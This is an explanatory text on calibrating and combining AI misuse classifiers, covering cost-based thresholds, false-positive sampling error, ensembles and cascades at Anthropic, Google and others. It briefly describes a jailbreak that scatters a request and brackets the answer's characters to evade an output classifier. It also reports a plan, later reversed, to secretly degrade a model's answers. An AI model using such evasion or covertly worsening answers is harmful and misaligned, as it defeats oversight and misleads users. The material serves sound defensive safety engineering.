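The weights can also come from an estimate of what each mistake costs. Let π be the share of traffic that is harmful, M the cost of a missed harmful request and F the cost of a false alarm. The average cost per request is then:

cost = π × M × (1 − TPR) + (1 − π) × F × FPR

Suppose the company lowers the threshold slightly, so that TPR rises by ΔTPR and FPR by ΔFPR. The change saves π × M × ΔTPR in missed attacks and adds (1 − π) × F × ΔFPR in false alarms. It pays off as long as:

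ΔTPR / ΔFPR > ((1 − π) / π) × (F / M)

The left side is the slope of the ROC curve at the current threshold. A typical curve is steep on the left and flattens towards the right, so the company should keep lowering the threshold until the slope has fallen to the value on the right side:

optimal slope = ((1 − π) / π) × (F / M)

This slope is steeper when harm is rarer or false alarms do more damage, which moves the best operating point to the left. If part of a curve bends inward, several points can have the same slope, and the company has to directly compare the overall damage from errors at each one.

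The normal model gives rough numbers for the classifier with an AUC of 0.95, assuming that one request in 10,000 is harmful.

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Optimal slope | FPR | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.002% | 4% |
| 100 | 100 | 0.08% | 21% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1.6% | 57% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 12% | 88% |

Google's weights of 50 and 5 correspond to a slope of 10 on the ROC curve. If one request in 10,000 is an attack, using this slope amounts to treating a miss as 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. The original weights of 50 and 1 correspond to a slope of 50, which at the same attack rate amounts to treating a miss as 200 times as bad.

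A fixed FPR also implies how many false alarms are as bad as one miss, even if nobody has calculated the number. With the same classifier and the same share of harmful traffic, an FPR of 0.1% is optimal if a miss is about as bad as 110 false alarms. That number seems far too low for help with a chemical weapon, although such requests may be much rarer than one in 10,000, and at one in a million the implied number is about 11,000. A single leaked answer also rarely gives somebody everything they need.

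The cost rule is hard to apply because nobody knows M, which depends on what the model can do, who is asking and whether the same information is available elsewhere. F is easier to estimate but changes with how the company responds to a flag. The formula is still useful for checking a threshold, because people can work out what an FPR implies about costs and argue over whether that is right.

### One million requests

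Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 100 are harmful, and its classifier has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 0.1%. The classifier flags 90 of the harmful requests and about 1,000 of the 999,900 benign ones.

precision = 90 / (90 + 1,000) ≈ 8%

Eleven of every twelve flags are false alarms, even though the classifier wrongly flags only one benign request in a thousand. For half of the flags to be correct at the same TPR, the FPR would have to fall from 0.1% to about 0.009%.

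Whether it is acceptable for only 8% of flags to be correct depends on what happens after a flag. A second classifier can easily check 1,090 extra texts per million. Automatic account bans would be indefensible, because they would hit eleven innocent accounts for every guilty one. Blocking falls between the two, since each benign request has only a 0.1% chance of being blocked.

The overall false positive rate (FPR) is an average, so it can be low even when the classifier often blocks one group of users. Suppose that 1% of a service's requests come from biologists and that all of the false alarms fall on them. An overall FPR of 0.1% then means that the classifier wrongly flags about one in ten of their requests and none of anyone else's. A company should therefore also check the FPR within professions that work near the forbidden subjects.

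### How many benign texts a threshold needs

A threshold for a low FPR depends on the few highest-scoring benign prompts in the calibration set. With 200 benign prompts and a target of 1%, the threshold is the third-highest score, so two prompts score above it. Removing one unusual prompt from the set could change the threshold substantially.

If the scores have no ties and the calibration prompts are a random sample of real traffic, the score of a new benign prompt is equally likely to fall into any of the 201 gaps around the 200 sorted scores. Three of those gaps lie above the threshold, so the average FPR on new prompts is 3 / 201, or about 1.5%, which is 50% higher than the company intended. The true FPR depends on which 200 prompts were sampled, and has a 95% chance of being between about 0.3% and 3.6%.

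The error in a measured FPR depends more on how many benign texts score above the threshold than on the size of the whole set. If k benign texts score above it, the typical relative error is roughly 1 / √k, which is about 70% for two texts and 10% for 100. To have 100 texts above the threshold, a company needs 10,000 benign texts for an FPR of 1%, and 100,000 for an FPR of 0.1%.

If a safeguard flags none of n benign texts, the upper limit on its FPR is about 3 / n at 95% confidence. For example, if the true FPR is p, the chance of seeing no flags in 3,000 benign texts is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which is about 5% at p = 0.1%. Seeing no flags therefore rules out an FPR much above 0.1%, but it can't show that the FPR is 0.01%.

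Weighted errors also have sampling error. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, Kramár and colleagues calculated the uncertainty of each error rate from the number of test examples, then combined these uncertainties using the squares of the weights. Uncertainty in the FPR on ordinary prompts, which has a weight of 50, therefore contributes 100 times as much to the variance as equal uncertainty in a miss rate with a weight of 5. A company with such weights should spend most of its effort collecting ordinary prompts.

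A larger calibration set reduces sampling error but does not correct for differences between that set and real traffic. A threshold chosen using 100,000 academic test prompts can still fail on prompts from real users.

### Calibrating a streamed response

A service stops a streamed response as soon as one score crosses the threshold, so the threshold has to be calibrated on the highest score in each benign response. Calibrating it on individual token scores would cause far too many false alarms.

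Suppose a company sets a threshold that 0.1% of benign tokens exceed, and a typical response has 500 tokens. If the scores were independent, the share of benign responses with at least one flag would be:

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

Neighbouring tokens share most of their context, so their scores tend to rise and fall together, and the real figure would be below 39%. If all tokens in a response had the same score, the figure would be 0.1%. Finding where a given classifier lies between these two values requires measuring whole responses.

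The correct procedure is to run the classifier on each benign response exactly as the service would, record the highest score, and take the quantile of those maxima. An exchange classifier also scores the prompt, so its maximum has to include that score.

The scoring used to set the threshold has to match the live service in every detail. Cunningham and colleagues, for example, evaluated Anthropic's probe with the smoothing used in deployment, not the smoothing used in training. PGuard can score every token or only every tenth one. The highest score across all tokens is at least as high as the highest across every tenth token, so a threshold calibrated on every tenth token will flag more responses if the service later scores every token.

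The length and source of the responses used for calibration also matter. A threshold calibrated on short chat answers will flag too many long reports, because they contain more scores and so have more chances to exceed it. WildChat's answers come from ChatGPT, so unless Anthropic generated new answers to the WildChat prompts, it set thresholds for Claude's responses using text written by another company's model.

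### Separate thresholds for categories and stages

A safeguard that covers many kinds of harm can have a threshold for each. PGuard gives every text 29 scores, one per category, and flags the text if any score reaches its threshold. The thresholds also differ between prompts and responses, between text alone and text with images, and between versions of the classifier. Each version that handles images therefore has 29 × 2 × 2 = 116 thresholds.

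One reason to set separate thresholds is that crude insults and requests for weapons differ in how common they are and in how much harm a miss does, so the cost formula gives them different optimal slopes. A score of 0.6 may also mean something different in each category or at each stage. *PGuard* lists thresholds for three versions built on the same language model, Qwen3-8B. The stateless version scores each token on its own, while the GRU and EMA versions also keep a running summary of earlier text.

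| PGuard version | Weapons, prompt | Weapons, response | Drug crimes, prompt | Drug crimes, response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stateless | 54% | 55% | 36% | 82% |
| GRU | 61% | 79% | 83% | 97% |
| EMA | 65% | 34% | 25% | 38% |

For weapons, the GRU version has a higher threshold for responses than for prompts, and the EMA version has a lower one. The two versions' scores probably run on different scales, because a policy about which stage deserves more caution should put the thresholds in the same order in both. A company that replaces its classifier therefore can't keep the old thresholds, even if its policy is unchanged.

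Separate thresholds for each category make the total FPR harder to control. If each of 29 categories flags 0.1% of benign texts, the safeguard as a whole flags between 0.1%, if every category flags the same texts, and 2.9%, if each flags different ones. The company has to measure the combined rate and then divide it among the categories.

Setting a separate threshold for each category also requires enough data for every category. Many of PGuard's thresholds for images with text are exactly 10%, which looks like the lowest value the calibration allowed. The validation data for those categories may have contained too few examples to find a better value. A sensible compromise would be to set separate thresholds for a few serious categories and a shared one for the rest.

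### Testing a threshold on live traffic

In a shadow deployment, the safeguard scores real requests and the company records what it would have blocked, but users still get their normal answers. Anthropic tested its newest system this way on Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout December 2025, and the system flagged 0.05% of traffic.

Production traffic is unlabelled, but its flag rate still limits the FPR. Every false alarm is a flag and nearly all requests are benign, so the FPR can't be much higher than the flag rate. If harmful requests are very rare, the two are almost equal. The company can therefore adjust its threshold using scores from its own users' requests instead of a public dataset. Refusal rates can differ considerably between the two sources. Two earlier Anthropic systems, calibrated to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, refused only about 0.04% and 0.07% of production traffic.

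Live traffic also provides far more data. A million requests with a flag rate of 0.05% give 500 flags, enough to estimate the rate to within about 5%. Reviewers can read a sample of the flagged requests to estimate precision, if the company's privacy rules allow.

A shadow deployment reveals little about the TPR, because the company doesn't know how many harmful requests went unflagged. It also can't show how people react to a block. Some innocent users will rephrase a blocked question several times and trigger more flags, and attackers will look for wording that passes.

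### Claude Fable 5

This tradeoff became a subject of public argument when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes Fable 5 as identical to Claude Mythos 5 except for Fable 5's restrictions. These covered security, biology, chemistry and distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. When a classifier flagged a request, the service sent it to the older Claude Opus 4.8.

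Complaints began within hours of the launch. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" caused the service to switch to the older model the next day, though the same question later got a normal answer. IlSoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports that the immunologist Derya Unutmaz triggered the safeguards with standard cancer terminology.

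Anthropic had said that fewer than 5% of sessions would trigger a switch. This promise is looser than it may sound, because a session can contain many requests. If each session has 20 requests and flags are independent, 5% of sessions corresponds to about 0.26% of requests, which is still more than twice the 0.1% that Anthropic used on WildChat. The promise could hold even if an immunologist saw a switch every day, since most sessions have nothing to do with biology.

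Anthropic was strict because of Fable 5's hacking abilities. In April it had decided not to release Mythos to the general public because that model was so good at hacking, and Understanding AI explains that Fable 5 has the same abilities once its safeguards are removed. In the cost formula, a more capable model raises M, the cost of a miss. Handing flagged requests to Opus 4.8 lowers F, the cost of a false alarm, because the user still gets an answer. Both changes flatten the optimal slope, which justifies a lower threshold with more false alarms.

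This is a good argument for strict hacking filters, but it doesn't explain why a question about protein should trigger a biology filter. A good classifier should score that question well below any reasonable threshold. The mistake suggests a problem with the classifier or its training data, which raising the threshold would only partly hide. Anthropic said it was working to reduce such false positives.

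The angriest criticism was of Anthropic's plan to make Fable 5's answers worse, without telling the user, when a request appeared to be aimed at developing advanced language models. According to IlSoftware.it, the affected subjects included distributed training and the design of AI chips. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert called the plan "appalling", and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, called it "shockingly hostile". Critics argued that researchers could no longer measure the model's abilities reliably, and that users had no reason to trust a model that might secretly be giving them worse answers.

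The critics were right about the secrecy. People who don't know that a classifier flagged them can't report a mistake, so the company loses one of its best sources of information about false alarms, which it needs for choosing a threshold. Anthropic yielded to the criticism the day after the launch and announced that these requests would also go openly to Opus 4.8.

Handing flagged requests to a fallback model has a drawback that grows with the number of flags. Fable 5 later went offline during a dispute over US export controls and came back with stricter safeguards. AInauten's *Fable 5 Returns with Stricter Safeguards and Opus Fallbacks* warns that these can flag ordinary debugging, and cites a report that benchmark scores fell roughly ten points from the June version. Such a score mixes the work of two models, so a tester who wants to assess Fable 5 alone first has to find out which answers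 it wrote.

*Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Anthropic deliberately kept cybersecurity tasks out of Claude Opus 5's training, and that the model's hacking safeguards switch users to Opus 4.8 less often than Fable 5's do. If the training choice made the model less useful to attackers, each attack the safeguards miss does less harm, so Anthropic can set a higher threshold.

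## Combining several classifiers

If no threshold gives a company an acceptable TPR and FPR, it can add a second classifier. The two can run side by side, with either able to block a text, or in sequence, with the one that uses less compute filtering which texts go to the other. In both designs, the gain depends on whether the second classifier correctly classifies texts that the first misclassifies.

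### Two filters, either of which can block

Suppose a service runs two classifiers, each with an FPR of 0.1% and a TPR of 80%, and blocks any text that at least one of them flags. Adding the two rates counts some texts twice, so:

combined rate = first rate + second rate − share of texts that both flag

The combined FPR stays at 0.1% if both classifiers flag the same benign texts, and rises to 0.2% if they flag different ones. The combined TPR is 80% if both catch the same attacks, and 100% if each catches everything the other misses.

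With independent errors, the second classifier misses 20% of the attacks that got past the first, just as it misses 20% of attacks in general. The combined FPR is then just under 0.2%, and the combined TPR is:

1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 96%

Classifiers' errors are rarely independent, because a request hidden in a riddle is harder for almost any classifier to recognise than a blunt one. The attacks that get past the first classifier therefore tend to be hard for the second one too. If the first misses 20% of attacks and the second misses 60% of those, the combined TPR is 1 − 0.2 × 0.6, or 88%.

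Even 88% may overstate the second classifier's benefit, because the company could also catch more attacks by lowering the first classifier's threshold and accepting the same extra false alarms. In the normal model with equal spread, a classifier that catches 80% of attacks at an FPR of 0.1% catches about 85% at 0.2%. If adding the second classifier doubles the false alarms, it has to catch over a quarter of the attacks the first one misses to match that.

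Anthropic's older pair of input and output classifiers works this way, since either can stop an exchange. Because they read different texts, they should be less likely to miss the same exchanges. But an attacker can make both fail on the same exchange. Cunningham and colleagues describe a prompt that splits its request into scattered pieces and tells the model to put brackets between all the characters of its answer, which hides the answer from the output classifier.

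A service could also block only what both classifiers flag. In the example, the combined FPR would then be at most 0.1%, and the combined TPR would be between 60% and 80%, or 64% if their errors are independent. Few companies would choose this for two equally good filters, but many cascades follow the same logic.

### Averaging the scores

Combining verdicts ignores how close each score was to its threshold. Suppose a service blocks a text if either of two classifiers gives it a logit above 2. A text that scores 1.8 on both gets through, although both scores are just below the threshold. A text that scores 2.1 on one and −4 on the other gets blocked. The averages are 1.8 and −0.95, so a threshold of 1.5 on the average would reverse both decisions.

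A combination of this kind is called an ensemble. With a weight α between 0 and 1, its score is:

z = α × z₁ + (1 − α) × z₂

The normal model shows how much correlation matters. Take two equally good classifiers whose scores have a correlation of ρ, both among harmful texts and among benign ones. Averaging leaves the distance d between the two groups unchanged, but reduces the variance within each group from 1 to (1 + ρ) / 2. Measured in standard deviations, the distance becomes:

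d × √(2 / (1 + ρ))

If each classifier alone catches 80% of attacks at an FPR of 0.1%, the average does as follows at the same FPR.

| Correlation ρ | TPR of the average |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99% |
| 0.5 | 93% |
| 0.8 | 85% |
| 0.9 | 83% |
| 1 | 80% |

Suppose either classifier can block, and the company tightens both thresholds to keep the total FPR near 0.1%. Each then catches about 74% of attacks, and together they catch 93% if their errors are independent. Averaging their scores catches 99% in the same situation. However, most of that advantage comes from the low correlation, and two classifiers trained on the same data in the same way may well have a correlation of 0.8 or more.

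Cunningham and colleagues tested ensembles on the roughly 7,000 attack exchanges they had used for their probe. The ensembles drew on three classifiers, which were the probe, a small separate classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, and an extra-small one about a third of that size. The probe and the small classifier made the best pair, and missed far fewer attacks than either did alone. Combining the two separate classifiers helped only modestly, even though that pair costs more to run.

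The weight α for each pair was chosen on the test data, which makes every ensemble look somewhat better than it would on new attacks. But equal weights were close to optimal for the best pair, so the choice of α can't explain much of the gain.

Cunningham and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation to find out why the probe combined so well. This ranks the exchanges by each classifier's score and measures how similar the two rankings are, with 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation between the probe and the small classifier was lower than that between the two separate classifiers. They suggest that the probe picks up different signals, although all three were trained on exchanges from the same distribution. This is plausible because the probe reads the activations of the model under attack, while the other two read only the text.

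The drop in missed attacks is better evidence than a low rank correlation, which helps explain the drop but would not be enough on its own. A classifier that gave random scores would have a correlation near zero with every other classifier and would be useless in an ensemble. Two classifiers could also rank easy attacks differently and still miss the same difficult ones.

### Two ways to run a cascade

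In a cascade, the costlier classifier reads only what the cheap one escalates. If the first stage costs c₁ per text, the second costs c₂ and the first escalates a share e of the traffic, then:

average cost = c₁ + e × c₂

This assumes that escalated texts are about as long as the rest. When the first stage is a probe, c₁ is almost zero, so the cost depends almost entirely on how many texts the probe escalates.

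Google's Gemini cascade uses two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂, on the probe's score:

- At or below τ₁, the service allows the prompt.
- Between τ₁ and τ₂, Gemini 2.5 Flash reads the prompt and decides.
- At or above τ₂, the service flags the prompt without asking Flash.

Anthropic's cascades escalate everything above a single threshold and allow everything below it. The first stage never flags an exchange by itself.

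The difference matters most for texts with very high first-stage scores. Google's rule flags these without a second check, which avoids rereading blatant attacks and catches some that Flash would have wrongly allowed. But it also flags any harmless prompt that scores above τ₂. Anthropic's rule gives every suspicious exchange a second check, which is useful because Anthropic's probe flags too many benign scientific questions.

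The first stage can screen for a topic rather than for attacks. *Exstill* (2026), a paper about chip design, describes OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse of GPT-5's thinking models. A fast classifier detects the topic, and a reasoning model then decides whether the user may see the response. Cunningham and colleagues point out that Anthropic's first stage looks for jailbreak attempts instead. A topic filter escalates many more conversations with innocent biologists, which uses some extra compute, and it can miss an attack that disguises the subject, but it doesn't require judging anyone's intentions.

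### The first stage sets a ceiling

If a service can flag only what the first stage escalates, the system's TPR can't exceed the share of attacks that the first stage escalates. Suppose the first stage escalates 95% of attacks and the second catches 90% of those:

system TPR = 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5%

Even a perfect second stage would raise this only to 95%. Google's rule has the same limit, because no attack that scores at or below τ₁ reaches Flash. A company should therefore set the first stage's threshold low, as Anthropic did, and let the second stage filter out the false alarms.

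The stages' FPRs multiply in the same way. If the first stage escalates 5% of benign texts and the second flags 1% of those, the system's FPR is 0.05 × 0.01, or 0.05%. The 1% has to be measured on escalated texts, because these are the benign texts that look most like attacks, and the second stage will usually flag a larger share of them than of ordinary traffic. If the second stage has an FPR of 0.1% on all benign texts and all its false alarms are among the 5% that are escalated, it flags 2% of the benign texts it receives. The system's FPR is then still 0.1%, so the cascade saves compute but produces as many false alarms as the second stage would alone.

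The ceiling also cuts the ROC curve short. With the first threshold fixed, lowering the second can at most make the system flag everything it escalates, which gives an FPR of 5% and a TPR of 95% in this example. The system's AUC therefore depends on how the researchers filled in the rest of the curve, but its TPR at a low FPR does not.

*PGuard* describes a two-stage test on responses to jailbreak prompts. Its own classifier escalated suspicious responses to a separate reasoning classifier called YuFeng-XGuard.

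| System | Precision on responses | TPR on responses |
|---|---|---|
| PGuard alone | 95.00% | 86.36% |
| YuFeng-XGuard alone | 90.48% | 86.36% |
| PGuard, then YuFeng-XGuard | 100.00% | 86.36% |

*PGuard* attributes the unchanged TPR to the first stage's ceiling. The ceiling is real, but it probably didn't limit the system here. YuFeng-XGuard reached only 86.36% when it read every response, so escalating more of them would not have helped. If its verdicts were the same in both runs, the two classifiers must have caught exactly the same attacks, and a rule that let either of them block would not have caught any more.

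The two classifiers had no false alarms in common, so requiring both to agree raised precision to 100%. The percentages are consistent with a test of only 22 harmful responses, three of which both classifiers missed, so a slightly larger test could easily have given different results.

The benign figures come from a much larger set of Alpaca responses. The PGuard classifier escalated 0.215% of them, and the system blocked 0.056%, or 16 responses, after the second check. YuFeng-XGuard alone blocked 0.144%. On similar harmless traffic, the second stage would check about one response in 465.

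### Error against compute

A single classifier has one threshold, and moving it traces one ROC curve. A cascade with two thresholds has a different operating point for each pair of thresholds, and each point requires a certain amount of compute. Two pairs may give the same FPR while one escalates ten times as much traffic as the other. A ROC curve doesn't show this difference, so researchers also plot error against compute.

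*GLiNER Guard* (2026) gives two such points for one cascade. Its first stage has 147 million parameters and passes uncertain cases to the 8-billion-parameter YuFeng-XGuard. At one setting, the cascade escalated 43% of prompts and 35% of responses from PolyGuard, a multilingual test set, and its F1 scores were 77.4 and 65.0 out of 100. At a stricter setting, it escalated 62% and 58%, and F1 rose to 81.1 and 70.2. The second setting is better only if the company is willing to pay for about 50% more calls to YuFeng-XGuard.

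Kramár and colleagues worked out how to find the best pair of thresholds at every cost. Start with Flash judging every prompt, then let the probe take over some of them to save money. The probe can take the k prompts with the lowest scores and call them all benign, or the k with the highest scores and call them all harmful. Let L(k) be the change in error from taking k prompts at the low end, and R(k) the change at the high end. If the probe takes kₗ prompts at the low end and kᵣ at the high end:

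total change in error = L(kₗ) + R(kᵣ)

The choice at one end doesn't affect the error at the other, so the researchers can work out each end separately. They then combine the results by always taking the saving that adds the least error per Flash call avoided. Some savings reduce the error, because the probe is right about some prompts that Flash gets wrong.

This produces a set of separate points. A company can reach a cost between those of two points by randomly choosing which point's pair of thresholds to apply to each prompt. Kramár and colleagues warn that this could help attackers, who can resubmit a prompt until it gets the more lenient pair. The point with the lowest error always uses a single pair, so reaching it doesn't require randomness.

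### The Gemini probe with Flash

Used alone, Google's rolling-means probe has a weighted error of 2.64% and Flash has 2.04%. Kramár and colleagues report that a cascade of the two has a lower error than Flash alone and costs roughly one-fiftieth as much.

It may seem odd that adding a weaker classifier to Flash should reduce its error. If the service sent a random 8% of prompts to Flash, the error would be about:

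0.92 × 2.64% + 0.08 × 2.04% = 2.59%

The cascade does much better than this because it sends Flash the prompts with middle probe scores, where the probe tends to make its mistakes. The probe is more reliable than Flash on prompts with very high or very low scores, so sending those to Flash as well raises the error again.

The researchers say that the lowest-error cascade defers to Flash 8% of the time, but an appendix puts the share at about 3%. One-fiftieth of Flash's cost would cover running it on about 2% of prompts of average length, so that cost figure may belong to a different point on the curve, where the cascade beats Flash by a smaller margin.

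The evidence that the cascade beats Flash is also fairly weak. The error bars are wide and most overlap. The researchers drew the curve by trying thresholds on the test data, which favours the cascade because Flash has no threshold to tune. A modest correction to the error would hardly matter, though, because the cascade would still be the sensible choice if it only equalled Flash at a tenth of the compute.

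Using a more expensive model in the second stage didn't help. The cascade with Flash had a lower error than the one with Gemini 2.5 Pro at every cost, even though the researchers left out the cost of Pro's reasoning.

### Choosing what to escalate

Google's rule escalates the prompts about which the probe is least certain. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Delegate*, object that uncertainty says nothing about whether the second classifier would do any better. They define the value of a second reading as:

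value = probability the second classifier gives the correct label − probability the probe gives it

The task was to detect high-stakes conversations, which need not be harmful. In one example, which the test data labels low-stakes, a practitioner pasted in a wrist scan report. The probe's score for "high-stakes" was 0.05 and the second classifier's was close to 1, so the value was about −0.95. An uncertainty rule that ranked the conversations in a batch still escalated this one, which turned a right answer into a wrong one. In another example, a user asked how to damage somebody's car. The probe was confidently wrong, so the uncertainty rule did not escalate the conversation, although the second classifier would have classified it correctly.

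The correct label is unknown when a request arrives, so Pona and colleagues trained a second probe to predict the value of escalating. When at most 35% of conversations could be escalated, their method raised AUC by 4.0 points and accuracy by 2.8 points over the uncertainty rule. When the second classifier was weaker than the first probe, most escalations had a negative value, and averaging the two scores hurt performance less than replacing the probe's score with the classifier's.

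The idea is convincing, but the test provides little evidence about how safeguards perform at a low FPR, because half of the conversations in the data were high-stakes and the final evaluation used about 800 conversations. A value probe would also need retraining whenever the company changed its second classifier.

### Anthropic's two cascades

Anthropic's first cascade, which guarded Claude Opus 4, had an exchange classifier at each stage. The company fine-tuned the second from Haiku 4.5, and the first from an internal model that costs about a third as much to run. The first stage escalated about 10% of traffic. If the second stage costs 1 per exchange, the average cost is:

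1/3 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.43

The first stage accounts for about 77% of this compute, which matches the share that Cunningham and colleagues report. To reduce the total much further, Anthropic had to build a first stage that used less compute.

Its production system, which guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, uses a linear probe as the first stage. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier based on Haiku 4.5. The service then averages the two logits:

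final score = 0.55 × probe logit + 0.45 × classifier logit

If the probe's logit is 2 and the second-stage classifier's is −3, the final score is 0.55 × 2 + 0.45 × (−3) = −0.25. The classifier can therefore override the probe, although the probe's logit still affects the score. The probe's influence depends on how widely its logits vary compared with the classifier's, as well as on the two nearly equal weights.

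At the 0.05% flag rate from the December 2025 shadow deployment, a million requests would produce about 55,000 escalations and 500 flags, so more than 99% of escalated requests would go through.

| System | Compute, with the last generation as 100 | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Last generation (input and output classifiers) | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier alone | 150 | 0.038% |
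| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Production system | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Cunningham and colleagues report that the two-stage cascade uses 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier, and the production system about 40 times less. The exchange classifier uses the most compute of any system in the table. The production system uses about 8 times less compute than the two-stage cascade and about 29 times less than the last generation of safeguards, or 3.5% of their compute. That percentage is relative to the older safeguards, not to the compute used to run Claude.

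Part of the saving in compute came from updating the classifier that became the second stage, rather than from the cascades. The update cut compute to a third, which would bring the exchange classifier from 150 down to about 50. The first cascade lowers that 50 to 27.8, a factor of 1.8, which is somewhat less than the 2.3 that the rough calculation above suggests. The production design lowers it to 3.5, a factor of about 14.

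Cunningham and colleagues also report that, in an offline test on stored exchanges, a cascade of the probe and the small classifier used a hundredth of the compute needed to run the small classifier on everything. Nearly all of the cascade's compute goes to the second stage, so a hundredfold reduction means escalating roughly 1% of the traffic. The production system escalates 5.5%, so its reduction from the same baseline must be smaller.

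The production system refused a larger share of traffic than the two systems before it, but a smaller share than the last generation. The systems guarded different Claude models, and Anthropic measured most of the refusal rates in the first week after each deployment, so small differences in the rates may be due to the users as much as the classifiers.

Cunningham and colleagues also compare the production system's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from Sharma and colleagues' 2025 paper, which is more than seven times higher. The "last generation" system in the table is a later version of the 2025 design, with new classifiers and a threshold calibrated on WildChat. Its refusal rate was 0.073%, and the production system's is about a third lower. This is the fairer comparison for judging the new design, because much of the drop from 0.38% happened before Anthropic introduced exchange classifiers,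 cascades or probes.

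## Comparing safeguards on the same test data

Anthropic measured those refusal rates on different Claude models with different users, so the rates depend on more than the classifiers. To find out which of two safeguards is better, a tester has to run both on the same texts, use the same definition of harm, and compare them at the same FPR.

### What has to match

Even a shared set of texts can favour one safeguard. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 safeguards, using an uncensored Mistral model to write some of the harmful prompts. A small Mistral model used as a classifier detected about 97% of them and outperformed the others by a wide margin. When a different model paraphrased the generated prompts, that classifier's detection rate fell to 94%, while the other classifiers' scores barely changed. The Mistral classifier had probably picked up on the writing style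 of a related model.

The definition of harm can differ between countries that share a language. Chu and colleagues point out that prompts about same-sex marriage may need different labels in Singapore and Taiwan. The definition can also differ between tests. Waibl and colleagues label a prompt benign if it tells the model to ignore its rules but then asks for something harmless, such as a hot chocolate recipe. The policy in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* has a category for attempts to override the model's instructions, so flagging the same prompt would be correct under that policy.

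When safeguards are not compared at the same FPR, the one that flags the most tends to rank highest. Of the 19 systems that Waibl and colleagues tested on jailbreaks, the commercial product Lakera Guard had the highest detection rate, at 95.3%, but it also flagged 81.9% of the benign prompts.

### F1 at a default threshold

Papers on guard models usually report F1, as does the *GuardBench Leaderboard*, which covers more than 30,000 English prompts. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and TPR:

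F1 = 2 × precision × TPR / (precision + TPR) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives. F1 is high only if precision and TPR are both high, but it describes a single threshold, usually the one the developer chose.

Suppose classifier A's default threshold gives an FPR of 5%, and classifier B's gives 1%. The test has 100 harmful prompts and 1,000 benign ones.

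| | TPR at 1% FPR | F1 at 1% FPR | TPR at 5% FPR | F1 at 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 80% | 0.84 | 90% | 0.75 |
| Classifier B | 75% | 0.81 | 85% | 0.72 |

Classifier A is better than B at both false positive rates. But a paper that tests each classifier at its default threshold reports 0.75 for A and 0.81 for B, and wrongly ranks B first.

Whether Qwen3Guard outperforms WildGuard, another open classifier, also depends on whether Qwen3Guard runs in strict or loose mode. WildGuard's F1 of 0.708 on ToxicChat beats the strict mode but not the loose mode, while its F1 of 0.894 on Aegis beats the loose mode but not the strict mode.

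When Qwen3Guard uses the same mode on all seven English test sets, its average falls from the headline figure of 0.90 to 0.862 (strict) or 0.863 (loose), slightly below the 0.870 of PolyGuard, a competing classifier. PolyGuard might also improve with a better threshold, so this comparison still doesn't show which classifier is better.

### How the share of harmful texts changes the result

F1 also depends on the share p of test texts that are harmful:

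F1 = 2p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR + p)

This table keeps classifiers A and B at their default thresholds and changes only p.

| Harmful share | Precision of A | Precision of B | F1 of A | F1 of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78.6%, as in Waibl and colleagues' plain prompts | 98.5% | 99.6% | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| 7.18%, as in Chu and colleagues' data | 58% | 85% | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| 0.1% | 1.8% | 7.0% | 0.03 | 0.13 |

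Classifier A does better than B when most texts are harmful, because its higher TPR matters more. If most texts are benign, false alarms matter more and B does better, even though neither classifier has changed.

The area under the precision-recall curve also changes with p, while AUC stays the same. F1 scores and precision-recall areas are therefore not comparable across test sets with different harmful shares. A tester who has the TPR and FPR should recalculate F1 for a common share.

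### Comparing a verdict with a curve

Some products return only a verdict, so a test gives a single point on the ROC graph. A tester can compare such a product with a classifier that gives scores by setting the classifier's threshold to match the product's FPR and comparing the TPRs. If the product's point is below the classifier's curve, the classifier catches more attacks for the same number of false alarms. If the point is above the curve, the product is better at that FPR, but the test doesn't show how it would do at another.

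Comparing two verdict-only systems is easy if one has both the higher TPR and the lower FPR. Often, though, one system has both the higher TPR and the higher FPR, as with Lakera Guard and GPT-5.2 in Waibl and colleagues' jailbreak test. GPT-5.2, which was simply asked to classify each prompt as harmful or not, flagged 90.5% of jailbreaks and 15.9% of benign prompts.

Imagine a service that flags everything GPT-5.2 flags, plus a random 78.5% of the remaining prompts:

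FPR = 15.9% + 0.785 × 84.1% ≈ 81.9%

TPR = 90.5% + 0.785 × 9.5% ≈ 98.0%

This absurd service has the same false positive rate as Lakera Guard and catches more jailbreaks than Lakera Guard, which catches 95.3%. Lakera Guard's higher detection rate therefore isn't evidence that it distinguishes harmful prompts from benign ones better than GPT-5.2 does.

Two full curves can also cross. In the normal model with an AUC of 0.95, the curve for widely spread harmful scores (σ = 2) crosses the equal-spread curve at an FPR of about 16.5%. The classifier with the wider spread catches more attacks at FPRs below that point and fewer above it.

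When curves cross, neither classifier is better at every FPR, so the choice depends on the FPR the company can accept. A company with an FPR limit of 1% can ignore this crossing and choose the classifier with the wider spread. If the curves cross inside the acceptable range, the company can compare the expected cost of errors at each classifier's best threshold. A crossing at a very low FPR may also be a chance result of one or two unusual benign texts.

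### BELLS

Independent evidence about commercial safeguards was scarce in 2025. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) tested five specialised products on BELLS, a benchmark from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, and compared them with six general language models instructed to output 1 for a harmful prompt and 0 for a benign one.

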